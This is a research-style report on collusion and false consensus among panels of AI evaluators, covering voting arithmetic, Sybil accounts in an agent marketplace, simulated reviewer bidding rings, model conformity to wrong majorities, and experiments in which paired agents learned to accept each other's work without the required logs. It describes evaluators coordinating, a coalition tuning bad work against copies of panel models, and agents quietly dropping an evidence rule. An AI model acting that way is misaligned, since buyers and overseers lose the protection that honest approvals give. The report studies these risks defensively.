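# Collusion among AI evaluators and voters: how false consensus is made, how it is detected, and why it remains a governance problem

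## Panels of AI evaluators and what counts as collusion

An AI evaluator is an AI system whose judgment of a piece of work counts as one vote in a collective decision. The work is usually another AI system's output, such as an answer, a program, or a translation. The evaluators that vote on one item form a panel, and a fixed rule turns their votes into a result. People rely on that result because several judges seem safer than one. Collusion defeats the purpose of having several judges, because evaluators coordinate, or one owner runs several of them, and the panel returns a majority that only looks like independent agreement.

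*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) surveys the infrastructure for online markets in which AI agents hire each other. In the usual sequence it describes, a buyer's agent finds a seller's agent in a registry, the two agree on requirements and a price, and the buyer locks the money in escrow until someone approves the work. Suppose the seller delivers a program that cleans customer records, and nine AI evaluators inspect it and vote. If they vote to approve it, the escrow releases the money. If the buyer has also automated the next step, the program goes into use at once without any person having read it.

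An escrow contract can carry out every verdict correctly and still pay for bad work. Sun and colleagues passed AI verdicts on 120 written answers through a working escrow contract, and all 3,840 settlements followed the verdicts. Human raters had rated 72 of the answers below the standard for approval, but three sizes of one model, Qwen3.5, approved 57, 28 and 19 of them.

### Where AI systems vote

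Researchers and developers use panels of AI models to grade the output of language models. Each model on the panel gives a verdict on the same answer, and the majority verdict is used in place of a human grade. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes the hope that models from different companies make different mistakes because they learned from different data, but it found that large panels were worth only two or three independent judges.

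Agents also review each other's work within a single project. One writes code or runs a procedure, and another reads the code or the log and accepts or rejects it. In the experiment reported in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), an agent had to base its verdict on its partner's complete raw log, and accepting the work without that log broke the rules.

Some blockchain networks pay evaluators, called validators, in tokens to score work. In *InfiCoEvalChain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a network to test language models. Each validator deposits tokens, runs a benchmark, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its score. It reveals the score only after the deadline for submitting fingerprints, and earns more the closer the score is to the median. GenLayer, a protocol for automated contracts and disputes, uses validators that run different AI models. One validator proposes a result,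 the others work through the same case and submit encrypted votes, and a majority accepts or rejects the proposal.

Marketplaces give evaluators the most direct control over money. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for these marketplaces, lets a single evaluator address release the payment, but that address may belong to a program that pools a panel's votes.

### From votes to a decision

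A majority rule requires approval from more than half of the evaluators. A quorum rule requires a fixed number of approvals, such as six out of nine, and unanimity is a quorum rule that requires all of them. Stake-weighted voting weights each vote by the money the evaluator has deposited, so an evaluator with 30% of the deposits has 30% of the vote. When evaluators return scores instead of a yes or no, taking the median works like a majority rule, because anyone who controls more than half of the scores can set the result.

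Stake weighting addresses a problem in open networks, where one person can register a hundred evaluators almost as easily as one. Kleros, an online arbitration service, draws jurors in proportion to their stake, so, as Sun and colleagues point out, splitting a fixed deposit across many accounts gains nothing. But stake weighting also gives large depositors more influence than small ones, regardless of how well they judge.

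The voting rule can matter more than the number of judges. Sun and colleagues paired two small models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, and required both to approve an answer. The pair passed 17 of the 72 bad answers. The researchers then added a third model, Ministral 3 3B. Under unanimity, bad approvals fell to 13, because another veto can only remove approvals. Under majority voting, they doubled to 34, because any two of the three votes were enough. Unanimity also made the panel withhold more of the good answers and leave more cases undecided.

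### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published the first jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry describes a majority vote between two options, such as guilty or innocent, by voters who are competent and independent. Voters are competent if each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. They are independent if, once the correct answer is fixed, learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Under these conditions, a larger panel (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows.

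If nine independent evaluators are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A correct majority needs at least five correct votes, and the probability of exactly k correct votes is C(9,k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k evaluators out of nine. Adding the terms for k = 5 through 9 gives 0.901. With three such evaluators, the majority is right 78% of the time, and with five, 84%. Majority voting reduces accuracy when each evaluator is right less than half the time. Nine evaluators who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 27% of the time.

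The same arithmetic shows the cost of stricter rules. If each of the nine is right 70% of the time on good and bad work alike, and all vote independently, the results are:

| Approvals required | Bad work approved | Good work approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| 6 of 9 | 2.5% | 73.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.4% | 46.3% |
| 9 of 9 (unanimity) | 0.002% | 4.0% |

These are averages over all the votes a panel might cast. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) explains that confidence in a single result depends on the margin. With a margin of d votes, the majority is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where q = 1 − p. A panel of fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when it splits 8–6. In the panel of nine, the majority is right 70% of the time after a 5–4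 vote, no more often than one evaluator alone, and 99.95% of the time after a 9–0 vote.

All of this depends on conditions that AI panels often break. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists five: voters are equally competent, do better than chance, act independently, all cast a vote, and face exactly two options. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, the model GLM-5.3 gave no usable verdict on 39 of the 120 answers, nearly always because it had used up its output budget. Five of the eight models the researchers ran locally did worse than chance on the bad answers, each approving more than half of them. Adding voters did little to help, as majority panels of one, three, five and seven from that pool typically passed 44 or 45 of the 72 bad answers.

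GenLayer's documentation cites Condorcet's jury theorem as the basis of its design, but its version mentions independence and leaves out competence. GenLayer relies on the variety of its validators' models for independence, which variety may encourage but doesn't prove. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. This could happen with model judges, since training on the same good material may make each judge right more often but also leave them all with the same gaps.

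### Three explanations for a unanimous vote

Suppose all nine evaluators approve the program that cleans customer records. The program may be good, and each evaluator may have seen that. It may instead contain a fault that none of them can detect. Or some of them may have approved it for a reason unrelated to the program.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented but realistic example of shared error. Five agents, all variants of one base model, check bank transactions for fraud. Fraudsters find wording that the base model always misreads, so all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Two models from different companies can also fail together. When Sun and colleagues paired Qwen with Gemma, the pair approved 17 of the 19 bad answers that Qwen had approved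 alone. Gemma gave no usable vote on the other two, so it never voted against a bad answer that Qwen had approved. The two models may share a blind spot, but two lenient judges would also often agree by chance, and the researchers note that separating leniency from dependence takes a further comparison.

Another survey with the same short title, *SoK* (2026), on the security of AI agents in commerce, lists several ways coordination can arise: a seller bribes an evaluator, an attacker registers many evaluators to dominate the pool that a market draws from, or one party secretly runs both the seller and the evaluator. GenLayer presents the majority requirement as a defence against a compromised validator, and it is one as long as compromised validators remain a minority on the panel.

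A small amount of shared error or coordination makes unanimous approval much less reliable. Suppose half of all submissions are bad, and nine evaluators judge independently, each right 70% of the time, on 98 of every hundred items. On the other two, all nine approve regardless of quality. The cause could be a shared blind spot or a bribe, and the calculation would be the same. Independent judgment produces about two unanimous approvals per hundred items, almost all of them correct. The forced approvals add two more, and half of those are for bad work. A 9–0 approval is therefore right only about 75% of the time, compared with 99.95% if the evaluators were always independent.

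The record of the vote often won't show the cause either. Sun and colleagues prove that if a market's rules allow the same approved record to accompany both good and bad work, nobody can establish from that record whether an approval was wrongful. The exception is work that must meet a checkable condition, such as that a list be sorted, because the record can then include a proof that the delivered output meets it.

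### What counts as collusion

Evaluators collude when they coordinate in a way that is hidden from or forbidden by the people who rely on the vote, and that moves the result away from honest judgment. Judges who discuss a case openly before voting also coordinate, but they are not colluding, because the people who arranged the discussion know about it.

Researchers disagree about what else the word should require. Foxabbott and colleagues hold that agents collude against a victim when they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) criticises this definition for requiring intention and for leaving out communication, explicit or implicit, which the paper treats as essential. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion more broadly as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and notes that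 intent may be hard to ascribe to simpler systems. The broader definition seems better for evaluators. If an evaluator passes its partner's bad work for no reward, Foxabbott and colleagues' definition excludes the case because the two don't benefit jointly, yet the buyer loses as much money as if they had. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, likewise use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without making any claim about intent.

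Tacit collusion is coordination without any explicit agreement. It can develop when two evaluators deal with each other repeatedly and come to trade approvals. It can also arise because evaluators reason alike. Two copies of one model, with no contact between them, may each predict that the other will approve, and approve for that reason. Economists commonly separate explicit from tacit collusion by whether the parties communicate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that this distinction may not hold for agents whose communication looks very different from human communication.

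Correlated error is the tendency of evaluators to be wrong on the same items, whether or not they coordinate. A coalition that approves bad work produces it, and so do two honest copies of a model that miss the same bug. In principle, we could tell these cases apart by keeping the work the same and changing what an evaluator expects the others to do. If its vote changes, it was coordinating; if it still approves the faulty program, it misjudged the work.

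Conformity doesn't fit neatly into this division. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes agents that see each other's views and adopt them, until a claim none of them was very confident in looks settled. Their votes depend on one another, but nobody is directing the result. Whether this is collusion depends on whether the rules required each agent to judge separately. Sealed votes, as in GenLayer and *InfiCoEvalChain*, prevent the most obvious cause of conformity, which is seeing other agents' votes before casting one's own.

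Fake consensus is agreement that looks like many independent judgments but comes from coordination or from one controller. One owner voting through nine accounts produces it without conspiring with anyone. When nine honest evaluators agree because they share a blind spot, the consensus is not fake, since each made its own judgment, but a buyer who sees only the 9–0 result cannot tell the two cases apart.

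### Who has to act

A buyer whose program was unanimously approved but does not work must decide whether to demand a refund, pay for another panel, or accept the loss. The market's operator must decide whether to let those nine evaluators vote again and whether to confiscate their deposits. Confiscation punishes honest participants if the evaluators merely shared a blind spot, but leaving a coalition in place lets it approve the next job as well. Engineers can improve the evidence, but somebody still has to decide how much is enough and which mistake is worse. The time for that decision may also be short. On GenLayer, anyone can appeal an accepted result to a larger panel, but the result becomes permanent once the appeal window closes.

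Who can act against collusion depends on how the agents are governed. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues sorts deployments by the governance their agents share. A company that runs every agent can replace any of them. Organisations that share a platform under agreed rules cannot unilaterally control each other's agents, and an open network has no central authority. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) add that coordination is difficult to attribute to particular agents and that agents are easy to copy or modify, so a ban may block little more than a name. They also list the boundary between useful cooperation and harmful collusion as an open problem. That boundary depends on which kinds of coordination the people running the vote have chosen to forbid, so a better detector would not settle it.

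## How a minority of evaluators produces a false majority

A coalition can produce a false majority without holding most of the seats on a panel, because honest evaluators' mistakes add to its votes. The earlier panel of nine, each wrong 30% of the time, approves bad work by majority 9.9% of the time when all nine judge independently. If two of them approve it whatever they think, three mistakes among the seven honest evaluators are enough for a majority, and the panel approves the bad work 35% of the time. With three colluders, two mistakes among the other six are enough, and the rate rises to 58%.

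In general, if c members of a panel collude and the rule requires q approvals, bad work passes whenever at least q − c honest members wrongly approve it. The table gives the results for a nine-member panel deciding by simple majority. The second column is for honest evaluators who are wrong only 10% of the time.

| Colluders on the panel | Bad work approved, honest error 30% | Bad work approved, honest error 10% |
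|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 19% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 35% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 58% | 11% |
| 4 | 83% | 41% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Better evaluators help a great deal, but three colluders on the more accurate panel still raise the rate of false approvals more than a hundredfold. A coalition can also act only when honest evaluators are likely to be wrong. For example, a seller who knows which models are on the panel can test bad work on copies of them and submit only the kind they tend to miss. If honest evaluators are wrong half the time on such work, three colluders get it approved 89% of the time.

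A stricter quorum makes it easier for colluders to block good work. If approval takes seven votes out of nine, three colluders get bad work through only 7% of the time (at the 30% error rate), but they can block any good work, since three refusals are enough. A coalition working for a seller's competitor would prefer that rule because it makes the seller's work easier to reject.

Once the coalition has more than half the seats, no counting rule can recover the true score without further knowledge of how the corrupted judges behave, because they can imitate any pattern of scores. *RoPoLL* (2026), which studies how to combine scores from a panel of model judges, states this formally. When the coalition has less than half the seats, recovery is possible in principle, though the table shows how badly a plain majority vote can do.

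### Drawing panels at random

A market can make it harder for a coalition to get a majority if it draws each panel at random from a larger pool. Suppose 20 of the 100 evaluators in a pool collude and each job gets a panel of five. The coalition then holds a majority, at least three seats, on 5.3% of possible panels. If 40 of the 100 collude, it holds a majority on 31%. With nine-seat panels, these figures fall to 1.5% and 26%. Larger panels therefore protect well against a coalition that is a small part of the pool, but poorly against one that is close to half of it.

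These percentages cover only the panels that the coalition controls outright, but most of the harm occurs on other panels. If honest evaluators are wrong 30% of the time, a random five-seat panel approves bad work 16% of the time with no colluders in the pool and 39% of the time with 20. Nearly three-quarters of the false approvals in the second case come from panels with only one or two colluders, where mistaken honest evaluators supplied the remaining votes, so an operator who searched only for panels with a colluding majority would miss them.

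If a seller can send rejected work to a second random panel, the chance that at least one panel approves it rises to 63%, assuming the second panel's mistakes are independent of the first's.

If a seller can choose its own evaluators, three colluders in a pool of 100 are enough to guarantee a majority on every five-seat panel. The coalition's share of the pool then hardly matters, so a market that reports how few of its evaluators are suspect reveals little unless it also explains who picks the panels.

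### One owner with many accounts

The simplest way to gain influence in a random draw is to register more evaluators. Sybil identities are accounts or agents that appear separate but have one owner. In a pool of 80 honest evaluators, an owner who registers 20 accounts has the 20% coalition described above. With 54 accounts the owner has 40% of the pool, and with 81 the owner has a majority. The owner doesn't have to bribe anyone, and has no partners who might confess or change sides.

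Agoragentic, a marketplace where AI agents buy services from one another, published an account of one such attack. Two days after the market opened on 28 February 2026, an agent named Revenue Cell 27b3 registered as a seller and listed 15 services at one cent per call. Its customers were 30 agents belonging to its own operator. Some were created faster than a person could manage by hand, with eight created within 34 seconds and another four within two seconds. In under four hours, the 30 agents made 6,039 purchases, all from Revenue Cell. These purchases made up 96% of the 6,281 the market had recorded when its staff discovered the scheme.

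The purchases cost very little because the operator was paying itself. The market's code credited the seller with 95% of each payment, so on those figures the operator lost about three dollars in fees in total. The purchases took the seller past the threshold of 100 successful calls for the market's "Audited" tier and made its services look popular. When the market banned the seller, it lost a five-dollar deposit and the contents of its wallets.

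The market's existing safeguards did not catch this. An AI reviewer had approved the 15 listings before the fake customers arrived, correctly by its own criteria, because each listing returned valid responses. Agoragentic's developers had also written a detector for clusters of accounts created close together, but had never connected it to the scheduler that would have run it. Staff found the pattern through a manual audit of the database.

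The 30 accounts were used to make purchases, and nobody used them to vote or to judge anyone's work. The case still shows how easily one operator can create accounts that look like separate participants, and how counting transactions can turn their activity into reputation. A market that admitted evaluators based on such a reputation, or let every registered agent vote, could be manipulated in the same way. The evidence comes from the company itself and is not entirely consistent. The company says staff cited the inflated totals "for weeks", but the date it gives for the end of the clean-up is only twelve days after the market opened.

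Stake-weighted voting removes the advantage of extra accounts, but a market that gives each account one vote needs a way to check whether separate addresses have separate owners.

### Choosing which work to judge

A coalition can also steer its existing members towards the items it cares about instead of adding new ones. This is well studied in academic conferences, where reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review and organisers combine the bids with measures of expertise to assign them. In July 2026 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported evidence suggesting that reviewers for its 2027 conference had coordinated their bids outside the platform so that they could review one another's papers. It limited reciprocal assignments and warned that confirmed offenders could be banned for several years.

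*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates a conference, because nobody can rerun a real one with the colluders behaving honestly. The researchers gave 140 AI reviewers the research profiles of real people, generated 100 papers, and assigned three reviewers to each paper. Of the reviewers, 92 were also authors. About 18 of these authors colluded in one version and about 47 in another, in rings of two or three. Each colluder placed the highest possible bid to review its partners' papers, but only if they were in its own field, so the bids looked plausible. For every version with colluders, the researchers also ran an honest version with the same papers and reviewers.

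In the honest conference, ordinary bidding gave 28–30% of the targeted papers at least one reviewer from the ring. Collusion raised that share to 72% with the smaller group of colluders and 77% with the larger. Colluders scored the targeted papers they reviewed about two points higher, on a ten-point scale, than honest reviewers of the same papers did. The average score of those papers was almost 0.9 points higher than in the honest conference. Scores hardly changed for targeted papers that had no reviewer from the ring.

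One colluding reviewer out of three was enough to move the result because the simulation averaged the scores, which gives every colluder some influence. A median would have limited the effect of a single inflated score, although two colluders on the same paper would have controlled the median.

Collusion had a modest effect on the conference as a whole. The mean review score rose from 4.34 to 4.47 with about 18 colluders and to 4.72 with about 47. An independent grading agent had ranked the papers beforehand, and its top 30 shared 23 papers with the reviewers' top 30 without collusion, compared with 22.3 and 22.9 on average in the two conferences with collusion. Checking only whether the conference still picked roughly the right papers would have revealed little wrong, because the benefit went to a few authors. A similar pattern in a marketplace would leave overall accuracy looking healthy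 while particular buyers paid for bad work.

How much the rings could gain depended on the assignment formula, which weighted bids heavily. Raising a bid by one step counted twice as much as the highest possible expertise score. The rings would presumably have gained less at a conference that relied more on expertise. The researchers instructed the colluders to collude, so the experiment measures what coordinated bids can achieve. It does not show how often reviewers would try to collude or whether collusion could develop through repeated dealings.

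The bids were poor evidence for identifying the rings. Reviewers in the same field bid on each other's papers for honest reasons, and one detector that looked for dense groups of mutual bids had to flag 89 people to find 16 of the 18 colluders. Another detector, which considered only the very highest bids, flagged about four people. About three of them were colluders, so it missed about 15.

### Pressure on an evaluator who sees the other votes

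Extra accounts and well-chosen assignments work even when every vote is sealed. If evaluators can see one another's votes before they decide, a coalition can also change how honest evaluators vote.

In *Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus*, Bashir, Han and Shamszaman (2025) tested an AI doctor that prescribes medication after hearing from several AI assistants. They instructed four assistants to recommend the same wrong drug and justify it with vague talk of safety concerns and updated protocols. In one example, the assistants agreed on hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for high blood pressure, although the guideline treatment was lisinopril. The doctor noted that guidelines mentioned lisinopril, but it took the repeated agreement as a sign that practice had changed and prescribed hydroxyzine.

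The main test used 50 clinical questions and three kinds of doctor. One followed a script that accepted any recommendation shared by more than three assistants, one was told to respect the majority, and one had no instructions about the majority. The scripted doctor's prescriptions departed from the guideline answer in 100% of cases, and those of the other two did so in 98%. The researchers then added a verifier, a separate agent that could overrule a prescription after comparing it with the guideline, and the failure rate fell to zero.

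Those numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The scripted doctor was bound to fail because it had to accept whatever four assistants agreed on. For the other two doctors, the researchers counted any departure from the guideline answer as a successful attack, even a different dose of the right drug, which they report was a frequent error by the neutral doctor. They report no test without colluding assistants, so readers can't tell how much of the 98% failure rate the doctor would have produced alone. In a smaller trial on single questions, two colluding assistants were too few to mislead the doctor told to respect the majority, but the neutral doctor still failed, which suggests that something other than social pressure contributed to its failure.

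The verifier had a perfect record because it was given the correct answers. The study shows that a check with reliable outside information can overrule a unanimous panel, however many members have colluded, but it doesn't show that such information will be available. A guideline may settle the first-line drug for high blood pressure, but few software buyers have a correct version to compare with the program they ordered.

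### How strongly models follow a majority

The AI doctor study leaves open how much agreement alone moves a model. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) isolated that effect in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title. They randomly gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. Then they repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of what all the others currently supported, and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no instruction to agree, and no reward for agreeing.

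In groups of 50, agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus ended in complete agreement in all 20 runs. Agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly all the models, the researchers could describe the chance that an agent picks the first option with one formula:

P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's lead, as a share of the group. It is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone supports the first option. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. At β = 0, an agent chooses either option with equal probability. If 60% of the group supports the first option, m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent then chooses that option about 60% of the time, and the group never settles. With β = 3.75, the value the researchers used for comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, the agent chooses it 82% of the time,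 and a small early lead soon becomes unanimity.

The majority force weakened in larger groups for most models, which limits how many agents can reach agreement this way. ScienceAlert, reporting on the published version, which tested ten models, put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still coordinated at 1,000, the largest group tested. A panel of five or nine evaluators is far below any of these limits.

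All of these models are old, some dating from 2023, and the task had no correct answer. The agents had no reason to prefer either option, so they lost nothing by following the others. An evaluator that has read a faulty program has a reason to reject it, and we cannot infer from this experiment whether it would abandon that sound judgment.

Later experiments using questions with right answers suggest that models sometimes do, though much less often than the AI doctor's 98% implies. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the answers of seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The models gave up their own judgment for the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when asked to reason step by step first. The rate rose to 16.7% when all seven peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another group,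 even if the groups were only the labels "blue" and "green".

Soffer and colleagues also had one extra peer give the correct answer. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on people, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally from the same group as the majority had no effect on the models' conformity. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to the other, conformity rose to 21.4%. So an honest dissenter on a panel may not reduce the pressure to conform as it would among people, at least for models that answer without reasoning first.

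Even a small amount of conformity makes the nine-seat panel more likely to approve bad work. Suppose three colluders vote first, in public, and each of the six honest evaluators switches 13.3% of the time when they would otherwise have judged correctly. The chance that the panel approves bad work rises from 58% to 76%. At the lower switching rate of 6.7%, it rises to 68%. These figures are rough because Soffer and colleagues used seven unanimous peers rather than three.

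A coalition may not need to be large, however. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed to some degree, and that ten peers often had no more effect than five. The plausibility of the wrong answer mattered much more. Models readily moved to an answer close to their own and almost never to one far from it. Colluding evaluators would therefore do better to call a serious bug a minor one than to deny that it exists. How the peers are described can also matter. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a preprint by De Marzo's group in which models were more likely to accept a wrong answer from "scientists" or "judges" than from "kids" or "chatbots".

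When agents vote one after another, the early votes can influence the later ones. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics, and decide which to recommend. Some groups saw how many recommendations each song already had, while agents in the other groups chose independently. In all 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, seeing the counts moved the results away from the independent agents' preferences. When the list put the most recommended songs first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later choices better than the independent preferences did in every model.

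The more capable models in that experiment were less easily swayed, whereas in De Marzo and colleagues' groups the more capable models followed the majority more closely. The two findings are compatible if capable models rely on the majority mainly when they have no other basis for a decision, as when choosing between two arbitrary letters rather than judging lyrics. If so, stronger evaluators should resist pressure best on work they can assess well and least on work that is beyond them, which is also where people most want a panel's opinion.

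Resisting the crowd did not ensure that a group recovered from an early mistake. In the original song experiment, which used human listeners, popularity moved closer to independent taste over time in 15 of 16 groups. The AI groups that saw ranked lists showed no such trend on average. The comparison is loose, because people heard the songs while the models read lyrics, and taste in songs has no ground truth. But it gives some reason to doubt that adding voters to a running public vote will correct a bad start.

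A coalition that starts such a shift may not have to stay for it to last. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) added agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 ordinary agents, and later removed them. On one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents pushed the group to the side it did not normally favour, and it stayed there after they left. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, 225 stubborn agents moved the group only while they were present, because the model's own preference was too strong. The paper refers to small numbers of adversarial agents, but 35 agents added to 50 make up 41% of the enlarged group. An owner who can register accounts at the speed Agoragentic recorded could supply 35 agents in a few minutes.

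## How AI agents come to approve each other's work

Most of the coalitions described so far had an organiser, either an owner with many accounts or a researcher who told the agents to collude. Agents can also begin to approve each other's work without being asked. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied pairs of agents that reviewed each other ten times in a row, under a rule that any approval would break.

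### An evidence rule that agents could not satisfy

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the game in *PROVE* and later used it in their own experiments. In each of ten episodes, two agents work on separate tasks, such as checking a piece of code or searching a database. They exchange five rounds of messages, and each then accepts or rejects the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, which records every tool call the partner made. But each message can hold only 200 characters, so an agent can send about 1,000 in total, while a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000. Neither agent ever receives the complete log, so the rules require both to reject.

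After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth. Every correct verdict by either agent earns both of them 10 points. Each agent then writes a private note about why it earned that reward and keeps the note, along with the rest of its history, for later episodes.

In 93.6% of runs across ten models, the agents came to accept each other's work without the log. *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, adds that this became the settled practice in 79% of runs and that 66% of all episodes ended with both agents accepting. Luo and colleagues rescored ten of the task sequences from the published records and found wide differences between models. Pairs running Gemma 4 31B accepted each other's work this way in 14% of episodes, while pairs running Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 85%. Pairs running Claude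 Opus 4.6, which solved more tasks than any other model, did so in 82%.

The agents at first obey the rule to reject work when they have no log, but accurate feedback then teaches them to break it. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, a reviewer without a log earns an average of 10p points for accepting it and 10(1 − p) for rejecting it. The model that Luo and colleagues tested solved 87% of its tasks, so accepting earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. As the agents become more competent, a reviewer that obeys the rule is told more often that its verdict was wrong.

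In the published records, 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6 relaxed the rule in their private notes before they first accepted work without the log. After such a note, agents that were still rejecting work switched to acceptance in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. The notes may not cause the switch, since repeated bad feedback could produce both, but an overseer who could read them would have advance warning.

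Rzeczpospolita describes three ways pairs reached this point. Some negotiated openly, agreeing in their messages to accept because the full log would not fit. Pairs running Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 90% of runs. In other pairs, one agent tried accepting and received the reward, and its partner then lowered its own standard. Such imitation was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna (62.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 pairs most often converged silently (68%), with each agent deciding separately that it could ignore the rule. Monitoring only the messages would catch most of the Gemini pairs but could miss most of the Claude pairs.

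Shi and colleagues also tried rewarding agents simply for accepting. According to the newspaper, the rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash then fell from 72% to zero. An agent that only maximized points would have accepted every time. The newspaper's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as a way of judging the work accurately. The reward may also have looked like a bribe or a test. This is a second-hand report about one model, so it gives little reason to expect agents in general to turn down bribes.

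Accounts differ slightly on what happened when the researchers removed the agents' history. The newspaper says that erasing the agents' memory eliminated the practice, while Luo and colleagues say that restricting memory reduced it. *Sticky Collusion*, which tested three models in the same game, helps explain why both could be true. Its experiments began with 45 pairs that had already accepted each other's work twice. When the rewards stopped and both agents lost their memory, no pair resumed the practice. When the agents lost their memory but the rewards continued, many pairs learned the practice again, and those running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accepted each other's work in 79% of the next five episodes.

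Stopping the rewards without erasing memory did much less to stop mutual approval. After a notice that rewards had ended, pairs still accepted each other's work in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek. Pairs that had never received rewards never did so. The agents therefore needed rewards to start approving each other's work, but their record of their own past was enough to sustain the practice.

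### Whether this is collusion

Whether this was collusion is debatable, because most of the accepted work was correct. The agents were also instructed to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, and the message limit made it impossible to do both well. Neither agent needed a deal to earn points for a correct acceptance, since those points did not depend on the partner's decision, although each agent gained from persuading the other to accept.

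The agents in *Sticky Collusion* also showed little of the deceit that the word "collusion" suggests. In one test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and a truthful "no" lost its partner 10 points. None of the colluding agents' 60 answers was a lie. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for acceptance as a favour, the colluding agents agreed in only 2 of 27 cases. In another test, covering all three models, the channel began to carry complete logs and one agent's work contained a planted fault. Agents that had been accepting work without logs rejected the faulty work in 133 of 135 cases.

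The same experiments also give some evidence of coordination. After the rewards had stopped, the researcher replaced one agent in each pair with a new one. The new agents never accepted work without the log. Their experienced partners still accepted such work in 99% of verdicts with DeepSeek, 73% with GPT-6-Luna and 56% with Gemini. The GPT and Gemini agents had accepted it 88% and 100% of the time with their old partners, so their votes depended partly on the partner. The DeepSeek agents had instead learned to treat a summary as sufficient.

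Open negotiation to break a rule is collusion in the ordinary sense, and imitation fits the definition of tacit collusion. Agents that converge silently are more like two reviewers who have separately stopped following their instructions. In all three cases, people who rely on the approvals lose the same protection.

Figures from Luo and colleagues imply that, without logs, untrained agents running Qwen3.6-27B accepted 124 of 174 correct pieces of work and 21 of 26 faulty ones. Their approval was therefore no useful guide to quality, and looked accurate only because most of the work was good. If nine such reviewers voted independently, each accepting 72.5% of work regardless of quality, a majority would approve about 93% of both good and bad work. The panel of nine honest evaluators described earlier approved only 9.9% of bad work.

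### Training agents to wait for the evidence

Luo and colleagues tried to remove the behaviour through training while leaving the game, its feedback and the agents' memory as they were. Their method, PROVE, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat actions that score well. The training score ignores whether an unsupported guess happened to be right:

| What the reviewer received | Accept | Reject |
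|---|---|---|
| Complete log, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting scores better than accepting, however competent the partner is. Luo and colleagues calculate that, at this game's 87% success rate, an extra penalty for approving faulty work would have the same effect only if it were more than 11 times the reward for a correct acceptance, and it would have to rise as agents improved. With the log, a correct verdict scores better than refusing to look, so an agent cannot do best by rejecting everything.

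A program checks whether the log arrived by comparing it with the messages, so no model has to judge compliance. The training also scores an agent's messages and private notes by the verdicts they lead to, and its task work by whether the answer is correct. After four rounds of training, agents trained without the correctness score solved 80.8% of their tasks, compared with 86.7% for agents trained with it.

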